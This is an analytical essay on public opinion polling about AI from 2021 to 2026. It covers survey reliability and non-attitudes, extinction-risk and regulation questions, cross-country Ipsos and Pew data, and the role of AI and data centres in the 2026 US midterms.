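Someone who has never wondered whether AI could end the human race can still pick "somewhat concerned" from a list. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) analysed interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. This is the result we would expect if 6 people in 20 had a fixed view and the other 14 answered at random, because the 6 would repeat their answers and about 7 of the 14 would match by chance.

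Other researchers reanalysed Converse's data and concluded that people had stable views that the questions measured badly. Smith (1981) reviewed this dispute in *Nonattitudes* and thought there was no sharp line between an attitude and a non-attitude. He also reported that the share of people answering "don't know" typically rises by 20 to 25 points when a survey explicitly offers that answer, so polls that leave it out probably count many non-attitudes as opinions.

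Converse found the steadiest answers on subjects close to people's lives, such as jobs, and the least steady on more abstract ones, such as the role of government in housing and utilities. If that pattern holds for AI, views on AI and jobs should be firmer than views on testing frontier models. Americans seem surer about AI than about some other new technologies. When YouGov asked in March 2026 whether various industries needed more regulation, 8% were unsure about AI and 20% about cryptocurrency.

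### Asking the same people twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. It published the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean that people ranked in the same order both times and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country over ten years and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. People's opinions of AI were therefore about as consistent as their reports of using it, although their use may also have changed between interviews.

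Smith gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 for the policy questions Converse studied. That comparison makes opinion on AI look somewhat too stable, because Converse used a different type of correlation, which tends to give lower numbers, and the 0.64 leaves out about one person in eight, mostly people who were unsure at least once. Annenberg's interviews were also only four months apart, though this may matter less, since Converse's correlations were typically as high over four years as over two.

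The repeated interviews could also detect changes in opinion. Among people interviewed both times, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The share expecting AI to harm the country changed by only 1.4 points, well within sampling error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, just short of statistical significance. Annenberg does not report a correlation for that question, so views on regulation could be less stable than views on AI itself.

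Even stable answers may be weak evidence of what people think about AI. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times for *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, had more positive attitudes to AI. Purely random answers would not correlate with trust in this way, but people who know little about AI may be answering from a general feeling about institutions. A colleague of Jain's at The Argument, the magazine that published Jain's poll on extinction, warned that "the formation of public opinion on AI is literally happening in real time".

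### YouGov's check of its extinction question

In response to criticism of its first poll on extinction by AI, YouGov ran a second on 7–11 April 2023. The second poll left out the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and asked about a pause only after the extinction questions. It also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did, and asked only the others how concerned they were. It again found 46% of all respondents very or somewhat concerned.

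The unchanged result is good evidence that the mention of a pause had not created the concern. But YouGov also added questions that made people think about when humanity might end before they reached the question about AI. Those questions could have raised concern and offset any drop from removing the mention of a pause.

The second poll also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth of the nine.

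| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about alien invasion, which suggests that people say "concerned" rather easily. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Even without them, 36% of the sample were concerned about AI, so indiscriminate worry can't explain most of the result.

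Before YouGov named any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. So at least 23% expressed concern about a particular cause after expressing none about the outcome. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause evidently produces some concern on the spot, and this probably happens with AI too.

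### How likely, or how bad?

The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) criticised YouGov's question because people who say they are "very concerned" about the possibility of extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it.

In its own poll of 2,444 adults that April, Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and worry separately. It found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov, whose question set no time limit, had found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. In daily life, 72% worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. When people had to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

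A later experiment supports the criticism. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked 4,800 Americans in June 2024 to rate the likelihood and impact of different outcomes. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, but about equal in impact if they happened. People should therefore express more concern in response to a question that blends likelihood and impact than to one about likelihood alone.

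### Saying yes to everything

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, accounted for at least 8 points of agreement in the 2023 AIMS survey. Pollsters can reduce it by forcing a choice or by giving people arguments on both sides before they answer.

The University of Maryland surveyed people from opt-in panels for the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents read briefings and arguments that experts from each side had reviewed. They considered a proposal to require AI programs that make decisions in areas such as healthcare, hiring and banking to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found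 the arguments in favour convincing.

Those shares imply that at least 36% found arguments on both sides convincing. Some of them were probably just agreeing with each argument as they heard it, although a thoughtful person can also see merit in both sides. In the end 79% still favoured the test, so support for government testing doesn't depend on people being unaware of the objections.

Other polls make it unlikely that Americans simply say yes to regulation of any kind. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 79% wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 60% for cryptocurrency and 55% for tobacco. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters. They split 45% to 44% on whether too much or too little government regulation of business worried them more, with most Republicans on one side and most Democrats on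 the other. On regulation of AI, they split 68% to 21%, with majorities of both parties in the 68%, who were almost certainly those more worried about too little regulation.

### How far wording and persuasion move opinion

YouGov's second poll in April 2023 also tested three versions of its question about a six-month pause, each on a random third of the sample.

| Version of the pause question | Support | Oppose |
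|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Original, quoting the open letter's fears | 61% | 19% |
| Original, with critics' arguments added | 60% | 20% |

With about 333 people per version, a difference had to exceed roughly 7 points to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The original wording had received 69% support a few days earlier, 8 points more than in this test. That drop is larger than any difference between the versions and too large to be plausible sampling error, so the questions asked beforehand or the mix of respondents must have mattered more than the wording. The drop didn't last, as Pauketat and colleagues got 69% again with the original question later that year.

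Differences between pollsters can be much larger. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves. Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, which probably drew people away from the middle. Their samples differed too. They used nearly the same wording to ask whether a federal agency should regulate AI, yet Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and Monmouth 55%.

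Shifts are smaller in experiments that change what people read. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about existential risk and compared them with people who saw none. In two studies, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which is further evidence against the idea that one kind of worry displaces the other.

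Longer reading can also have a clear effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people a packet of articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that safety testing works. The first result is stronger because they were asked the same question before and after reading. The questions about testing were different each time and came in a fixed order, so part of that change could come from the questions. Among the other 718 participants, describing AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, made little or no difference.

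Favourable messages can also lower support for regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, presenting AI as good for the environment had this effect (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*).

Naming a politician may change people's answers more than giving them an argument does, at least among supporters of the other party. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports an experiment in which respondents were randomly assigned to different wordings of a question about transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 69% when no sponsor was named and 64% when Senator Bernie Sanders was, a borderline difference for samples of that size. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%, which is probably a real effect. Most AI polls describe policies without naming a politician,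 so they may overstate the support a bill would keep once it became a partisan issue.

People in these experiments may still have had views to begin with, since someone with a real opinion can also respond to new information. But the results mean that alarming news in the week of a survey could temporarily raise the level of concern it measures.

### Adding China to the question

Critics of strict AI rules often argue that they would benefit China, but many poll questions don't mention this argument. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. Change Research found a similar majority in March 2025, when the question said that stricter rules would make American companies less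 competitive.

Napolitan News (2026) found less support for regulation with a question that mentioned China. Its March survey asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to lead. Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict rules were, and 23% were unsure. Among those who chose a side, 57% said limited regulation. Gallup's 2025 question asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, without including China in either option, and 80% chose safety rules while 9% chose speed.

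These polls did not randomly vary the mention of China, so they can't measure how much it changes opinion, but comparing them suggests the effect could be large. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that Americans do care about the race. They still seem to prefer safety rules when presented with the China argument, but by a much smaller margin than the usual polls imply.

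### Who paid for the poll

Advocacy groups paid for many of the polls on AI rules, so their results could be biased towards regulation. Comparing them with independent polls on similar questions is one way to check. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on large technology companies, published a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters. It asked whether they agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, a format that can lead people to agree regardless of their views.

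| Question | Advocacy-funded poll | Independent polls |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce jobs | Tech Oversight Project, December 2025: 69% | Quinnipiac, March 2026: 70%; Pew Research Center, June 2026: 71% |
| Little trust in AI companies | Demand Progress, November 2025: 70% | Pew Research Center, 2026: 59%; Quinnipiac, September 2026: 74% |
| More worried about too little AI regulation than too much | Demand Progress, November 2025: 68% to 21% | Pew Research Center, August 2024: 58% to 21% |

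The advocacy-funded results are close to the independent ones on jobs and within the independent range on trust. The 10-point gap on regulation could reflect the sponsor, but the Demand Progress poll was also 15 months later and covered likely voters instead of all adults. These comparisons show no sign that sponsors have turned minority positions into majority ones.

Sponsors probably have more influence over what pollsters ask and which results get attention. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' work is threatened by AI, paid for a poll reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The headline seems to compare answers to separate questions, though it reads as if respondents chose between the two goals. People who support both could easily have answered differently if they had been forced to choose.

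### Which trends survive

Yes-saying does little damage to a trend if it stays constant, since constant errors cancel out. Non-attitudes are a more serious problem, because random answers can hide real changes. Suppose a share $s$ of respondents have real views and the rest answer at random. The measured level of concern is then

$$M = sp + (1-s)r$$

where $p$ is the share concerned among people with real views and $r$ is the share of random answerers who happen to pick the concerned answer. If $s$ is 0.3, as in the simple reading of Converse's result, a 10-point fall in $p$ lowers the poll figure by only 3 points.

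This weakens the evidence from flat trends. Pew's general-worry series makes a fall of more than about two and a half points from 2023 to 2026 unlikely. In this simple model, the correlation between two interviews roughly equals $s$, so Annenberg's 0.64 would raise that limit to about 4 points among people with real views. If opinions on AI were as unstable as those Converse studied, the limit would be about 8 points. Pew's series therefore still counts against a collapse in concern, but a modest fall among people with firm views is harder to exclude. Growing familiarity with AI could also hide such a fall, if people who once answered at random formed worried opinions.

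The rise in support for regulation is more likely to reflect a real change in opinion than the fall in fear of extinction. YouGov kept the same wording for the regulation question, and a general increase in people's tendency to agree would have raised support for regulating other industries by a similar amount. But YouGov changed the questions surrounding the extinction question over the years. The extinction figure also fell by 10 points, only slightly more than the 8 points by which YouGov's pause question moved within days without any change in wording.

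Support for safety testing held steady through the policy retreat in at least one series of surveys. The Program for Public Consultation found 81% in favour of government tests for decision-making AI programs in March 2024 and 79% in summer 2025, a difference well within sampling error. Support for government audits of these programs went from 77% to 78%. In the same surveys, support for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74%, so the stable results on testing don't just reflect respondents approving of every proposal equally each time.

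## Did concern fall in other countries?

In most countries with repeated surveys, worry about AI rose between late 2021 and 2023 and had not clearly fallen by 2025. The United States, where worry jumped and then levelled off, was therefore fairly typical. The further rise that some American polls found in 2025 and 2026 is harder to find abroad.

### The Ipsos AI Monitor

The broadest evidence comes from the Ipsos AI Monitor, an online survey of about 30 countries in which Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. Ipsos first interviewed 19,504 adults in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release (*Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). It repeated the question in 2023, then surveyed 23,685 adults in April and May 2024 (Ipsos, 2024) and 23,216 in March and April 2025 (Ipsos, 2025).

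| Nervous about AI products | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Great Britain | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| Canada | 49% | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| Australia | 51% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| France | 32% | 52% | 49% | 50% |
| Germany | 37% | 46% | 44% | 46% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 25% | 29% |
| South Korea | 32% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| China | 30% | — | 34% | — |
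| Average of the 25 countries in all four waves | 40% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

The last row is a simple average of the country figures. Ipsos's own averages (39%, 52%, 50% and 53%) cover a slightly different list of countries each time, so they are less suitable for measuring a trend.

The 2025 wave averaged about 770 people per country. With a design effect of 1.5, a change in a typical country has to exceed about six points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Nervousness rose in all 25 countries between 2021 and 2023, by more than six points in 19 of them. The largest increases were in Italy (24 points) and France (20).

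Ipsos's average for nervousness fell two points in 2024. Ipsos asked whether nervousness had peaked or levelled off, and described the decline as well within the margins. Sampling error on an average of 25 countries would be little more than a point, so a small dip may have been real, but it had disappeared by 2025. Among the 29 countries with figures for both 2023 and 2025, nervousness rose in 15, fell in 8 and did not change in 6. No country's figure fell by more than six points, while Colombia's rose by 11 and Hungary's by 9.

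Single-country results can be erratic. In India, nervousness went from 58% to 51% and then to 65%, an unlikely pattern for national opinion over two years. The English-speaking countries look steadier, with average nervousness across the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia at 65% in 2023 and 64% in both later years.

People in Japan and South Korea were much less nervous throughout. Nervousness in South Korea jumped and then partly declined, as it did in several Western countries. In Japan it rose a little in every wave, by nine points in total, but was still the lowest of any country in 2025. China's two readings are too far apart in time to show what happened between them.

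### Nervous and excited

Ipsos began asking in 2023 whether AI products also make people excited. Respondents can agree with both statements.

| Excited about AI products | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% | 34% | 38% |
| Great Britain | 42% | 38% | 37% |
| Canada | 37% | 37% | 31% |
| Australia | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| Japan | 51% | 47% | 46% |
| South Korea | 76% | 73% | 69% |
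| China | — | 80% | — |

Excitement about AI was falling in East Asia, though it was still far higher there than in the English-speaking countries. South Korea's seven-point drop is probably real if the sample there was a typical size. Excitement in the United States had not clearly changed.

People became more likely to see benefits in AI even as they grew more nervous about it. Between 2021 and 2025, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 35% to 42% in the United States, from 38% to 43% in Britain, from 32% to 40% in Canada and from 37% to 47% in Australia. Nervousness rose by 11 to 16 points in each country over the same period. As with the American polls on feelings and on harm, a person can become both more uneasy about AI and more convinced of its benefits.

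Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in 2026, 62% of Britons were nervous about AI, about the same as in 2025, but only 29% were excited, down from 37%. The fall in excitement would be statistically significant even with only 500 people in each survey. The share who were excited had fallen 13 points since 2023, while the share who were nervous had not risen. The share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data also fell, from 42% in 2023 and 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

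In the 2026 Ipsos survey, an average of 50% of people across 32 countries were nervous about AI, compared with 53% across 30 countries the year before. If Ipsos only added two countries to the earlier list, those two would have to average about 5% nervous to explain the drop, but the lowest figure for any country from 2021 to 2025 was 20%, in Japan. Unless the list changed more than that, nervousness probably fell slightly worldwide in the year when Gallup found Americans becoming more negative.

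### Who answers online

Ipsos warned that its 2021 online samples in 12 countries, including Brazil, mainland China, India and South Africa, were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, so results from those countries describe the more connected part of the public.

This probably distorts enthusiasm more than nervousness. Averaged across countries in 2021, 59% of people with a high level of education thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with a low level. For nervousness, the shares were 40% and 41%. Nervousness also barely varied with household income (38% in the highest group and 41% in the lowest). These comparisons cover only people who were online, so opinion among everyone else could differ.

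Most of the countries that matter here, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, are not among those 12. A constant bias also would not affect the trend. But as internet access spreads, the sample may include more poor and rural people each year, and the resulting change in answers could be mistaken for a change of opinion.

### Pew's 25 countries

Pew Research Center asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in the spring of 2025. This single reading is useful for comparing levels. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited, according to the news site IT-Online. About half of people in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited.

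Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) noted that only Italy matched the American figure of 50%, and that the share was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. The headline is fair for this question, but not for Ipsos's survey that spring, in which Australians (67%) and Indians (65%) were at least as likely as Americans (64%) to be nervous, and only 44% of Italians were.

India is the most striking case, ranking near the bottom for concern in Pew's survey but near the top for nervousness in Ipsos's. This is partly because Pew asks which feeling is stronger, while Ipsos asks about each separately. In Ipsos's Indian sample, 65% were nervous and 65% were excited, so at least 30% were both. People with both feelings could easily tell Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. Ipsos's sample was also more urban and educated, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

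### Britain's own surveys

Two British survey series cover AI in more detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, has twice surveyed the public with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Both times, the institutes asked what would make people more comfortable with the use of AI. The share choosing laws and regulations rose from 62% to 72%.

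Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) covered over 4,000 adults in November 2022. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covered 3,513 people between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Sampling error does not explain the ten-point rise, because a change of about three points would be enough to rule it out even with a design effect of 2.

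Concern also grew about particular uses of AI. The surveys repeated questions on six uses. At first, people saw the benefits as outweighing their concerns for every use except driverless cars. Two years later, they saw it that way for only three: assessing cancer risk, facial recognition in policing and predicting whether someone will repay a loan. Perceptions of benefit were mostly stable, so the change came from greater concern.

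The share of people concerned rose especially sharply for AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, from 44% to 59%. But only 18% of the public had heard of this use in 2024, so many respondents must have formed an opinion from the survey's description. The rise is therefore better evidence that people had become more negative about AI in general than that they had a considered view on welfare decisions.

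The two surveys used different panels, so comparing them calls for some caution. Kantar conducted the first, according to UKAuthority's *Public sees benefits but supports regulation of AI*, while the second used a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruits at random. A change of panel can move results by a few points, but the effect would have to be very large to explain rises of 10 and 15 points.

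Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) dates the 62% figure to 2023, but the interviews took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect on opinion. The whole rise could therefore have happened by the end of 2023. If so, a modest fall in 2024 would not show up, just as it would not in an American series that started in 2022.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a UK government unit, surveyed 4,320 adults online in June and July 2022 and 4,225 in August 2023 for the government's tracker. Say's *Survey shows mixed public attitudes towards data and AI* reports that people became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society between the two surveys. Pessimists were still a minority in 2023, when 25% expected a negative effect, 14% expected a positive one and 58% were neutral, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows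 most people neutral on impacts of AI*.

The fourth wave surveyed more than 5,000 people, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it that December as *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). Trendall's *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (2024) reported that one of the survey's main conclusions was that concerns dominated public perceptions of AI. It also described opinion as split on whether AI's overall effect would be good or bad. This makes a large fall in concern seem unlikely, but a split could follow from either more or less pessimism than in 2023.

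The British surveys and the Ipsos results are broadly consistent. Worry rose by the summer of 2023, and demand for legal protection was higher in late 2024 than before ChatGPT's release. Nervousness then stayed about level until 2026, while excitement fell.

### Events or national politics?

Concern rose at the same time in 25 countries with different governments, so no single country's politics could explain it. This suggests a common cause, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of ChatGPT and its competitors, along with the news about them.

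A change in Ipsos's methods could also produce a rise everywhere. For instance, the company added its question about excitement after the first wave, and asking about both feelings might affect people's answers about nervousness. But the longest American series, which comes from another pollster's randomly recruited panel, rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. Ipsos found an 11-point rise in the United States over a somewhat longer period. The shared increase is therefore unlikely to be mainly an artefact of Ipsos's methods.

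The comparison also allows a rough test of whether Donald Trump's return changed how nervous Americans were. If it did, the United States should have diverged from similar countries between the 2024 and 2025 waves. American nervousness did not change, and the average for Britain, Canada and Australia rose by a third of a point. With 1,000 people per country, though, this test could miss a divergence of nearly six points. The 2025 interviews also began only two months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and well before the action plan or the Senate vote on the moratorium, so they can't show how Americans reacted to either of those later events.

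The level of worry clearly depends on national conditions, since Australians were more than twice as likely to be nervous as the Japanese in 2025. Ipsos suggests that low trust in government may partly explain the high nervousness in the United States, where only 31% trusted the government to regulate AI. That explanation fits the data poorly elsewhere. Trust was almost as low in Japan, at 32%, yet the Japanese were the least nervous. In India, 65% trusted the government to regulate AI, and the same share were nervous. Ipsos also found that a country's median age did not explain its attitudes.

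Politics can also change who is worried without changing the total, as it may have done among American Democrats and Republicans. Ipsos's national totals would not show whether concern had similarly shifted between parties in Britain or Canada. Judging by the international evidence, events and products probably drove the large rise in concern that countries shared by 2023, while national politics may have had more influence on the smaller changes since.

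## How much did AI matter to voters?

AI ranked low among Americans' priorities until the summer of 2026, then rose quickly. By October about one American in five placed it among the top five issues for Washington, still far behind the cost of living. Much of AI's influence in the November midterm elections came from opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, mainly because of concerns about electricity and water.

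How much voters care about AI has to be measured separately from which policies they support, because a majority's opinion puts little pressure on officials unless some of that majority will vote based on it. Suppose 80% of voters want a safety rule and 20% don't, but only one in 100 supporters would change their vote over it, compared with one in ten opponents. A politician could then lose 2% of the vote by keeping the rule and only 0.8% by dropping it. The large majorities for regulation and safety testing therefore don't show by themselves that the policy retreat was politically risky.

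### Where AI ranked

Of the rankings here, only Gallup's goes back to 2023. Each month Gallup telephones a random sample of adults, asks them to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words, and sorts their answers into categories. No more than 1% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", between December 2023 and June 2024 (Gallup, 2024) or between January and July 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows no higher figure through September 2026. In July 2026, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

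Some worry about AI could be hidden in other categories, such as jobs, but probably not much, since only 1% named unemployment or jobs in July. Respondents could also name several problems (the July answers add up to 133%), so AI didn't score low just because people had to choose one.

Asking people to name the country's most important problem is a poor way to track a minor issue, though. Almost no one named AI to begin with, so a fall in concern wouldn't be visible, and concern could rise a good deal before many people put AI first. Gallup's series shows that AI was far from the top of people's minds in the winter after the Bletchley summit, when governments were giving it so much attention. It can't show whether AI became somewhat more or less important to people after that.

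Navigator Research asks respondents to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. This question is easier and better for detecting such changes.

| Navigator survey | Chose AI among the top five |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| Early October 2026 | 21% |

AI gained four points in the first eight months and ten in the next two. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, the ten-point rise is more than twice the size needed for statistical significance. No other issue on Navigator's list grew as much in 2026. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, but about twice as many people chose healthcare (41%) or the economy and jobs (44%), and 61% chose the cost of living and inflation.

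The economy also topped voters' concerns in other polls that autumn. Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' leading priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

### What voters said in November

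The AP Voter Poll, the largest survey of the midterm electorate, covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)). About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026)). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

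The AP pollsters also asked about AI data centres specifically, and about one voter in four called them "crucial", according to Lundry (2026). *Data Center Doldrums*, the same paper, also reports NBC's exit poll, in which 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

The share of voters who called the issue "crucial" is a better guide to how many gave it real weight than the 56%, which supports headlines about a "data center election". Voters told NBC that nearly everything was a factor, including government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war with Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). The AP and NBC polls found similar shares for the stricter answer, "crucial".

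An experiment described by Lundry shows how easily a question can inflate an issue's importance. In late October, TrueDot.ai randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves for a survey that OpenAI paid for. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. It then asked only those voters how much. The 24-point gap is far too large to be chance.

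OpenAI needs data centres, so it had an obvious interest in evidence that they lose candidates few votes. But random assignment makes the gap hard to attribute to the sponsor. TrueDot also found that 3% of voters named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, which placed them 14th of 15 issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that NBC's October poll also put them at 3%.

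The table puts the autumn's results in order, from the most generous question to the strictest.

| Question | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot: influenced vote "a lot" or "some", asked directly | Data centres | 57% |
| NBC exit poll: crucial or major factor | AI and data centres | 56% |
| TrueDot: influenced vote, after a yes-or-no question | Data centres | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll: crucial | AI data centres | about 25% |
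| NBC exit poll: crucial | AI and data centres | 23% |
| Navigator: among top five priorities for Washington | AI | 21% |
| TrueDot: a priority for Washington in 2027 | Data centres | 10% |
| TrueDot and NBC's October poll: most important issue | Data centres | 3% |
| Gallup: most important problem, in people's own words | Computers and technology | 1% or less |

These results are compatible. Perhaps a quarter to a third of voters gave AI or data centres some real weight, and very few ranked them as their top issue.

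### Data centres and the fear of AI

Opposition to data centres grew faster in 2026 than any measure of worry about AI itself. POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that the share of Americans against building one within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed to new construction in their area, including 31% strongly opposed, while 21% were in favour and 30% neutral.

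Opposition was higher still by election day, at least among people who voted. NBC and CBS exit polls both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community. The two networks have pooled their exit polling in past elections, so the matching numbers may well come from the same interviews. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities opposed in every state with a closely fought Senate race.

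Most of the evidence suggests that opposition to data centres is not a form of concern about AI risk. If it were, the public would look far more alarmed about that risk, and far more willing to act on it, than other polls indicate. In TrueDot's survey, the leading worry about data centres was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Bills, the grid and water together drew about three times as many answers as harm from AI.

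An AP-NORC poll of 3,424 adults in July similarly found that a majority were extremely or very concerned about the effect of data centres on local electricity prices or water supplies (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). In Texas, 76% of voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electric bill, according to a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites.

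Voters also oppose data centres more the closer they are to home. Fear of AI would not explain this, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if it were trained in another state. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, they split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed building them in New Jersey and 65% opposed building them in their own town.

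Some people who want AI development to continue also object to having data centres near their homes. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But 40% of the same group opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 29% would support one.

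Annenberg's repeated interviews are probably the best evidence, because they followed the same people. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply between the two rounds, but the share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed. Something other than a new fear of AI must have driven most of that rise.

Concerns about data centres and AI do overlap. The 15% who gave harm from AI as their main worry about data centres are a substantial minority. About six in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted to limit the number of new data centres, which goes beyond keeping them out of their own town. People may also count higher bills among the harms of AI. In Annenberg's first survey, only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. In AP-NORC's polling, the share highly concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, mostly because concern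 grew among Democrats.

But safety testing does not address these harms. When Navigator Research asked people in October to pick their top two concerns about AI itself, the most common choice, at 44%, was safety and security, which included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Effects on the economy and on society followed at 35% each. Energy costs were also an option but did not reach the top three. People's reasons for worrying about AI seem largely different from their reasons for opposing a nearby data center.

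### Votes on local measures

On 3 November some voters also voted directly on data centres. Lundry, who built a tracker for these contests, counted 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Reason counted 41 measures and two defeats for that side. The tally depends on what counts as a data-centre measure, but the side that wanted restrictions won nearly all of them in both counts.

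Votes are better evidence than poll answers of how much an issue matters to people, because voters had to act on their opinion. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of land for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. But these places don't represent the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a project is planned or feared, and 260,000 votes is a tiny part of a national electorate.

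Support for restrictions also depended on how concrete the proposal was. It averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres, 79% on specific projects, and 51% on five procedural rules that did not mention data centres, such as adopting township zoning. This pattern fits opposition to particular buildings better than a general wish to control AI. It also suggests that a national rule on model testing, which is more abstract than any of these measures, would attract fewer committed voters than the data-centre results imply.

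### Did AI decide any race?

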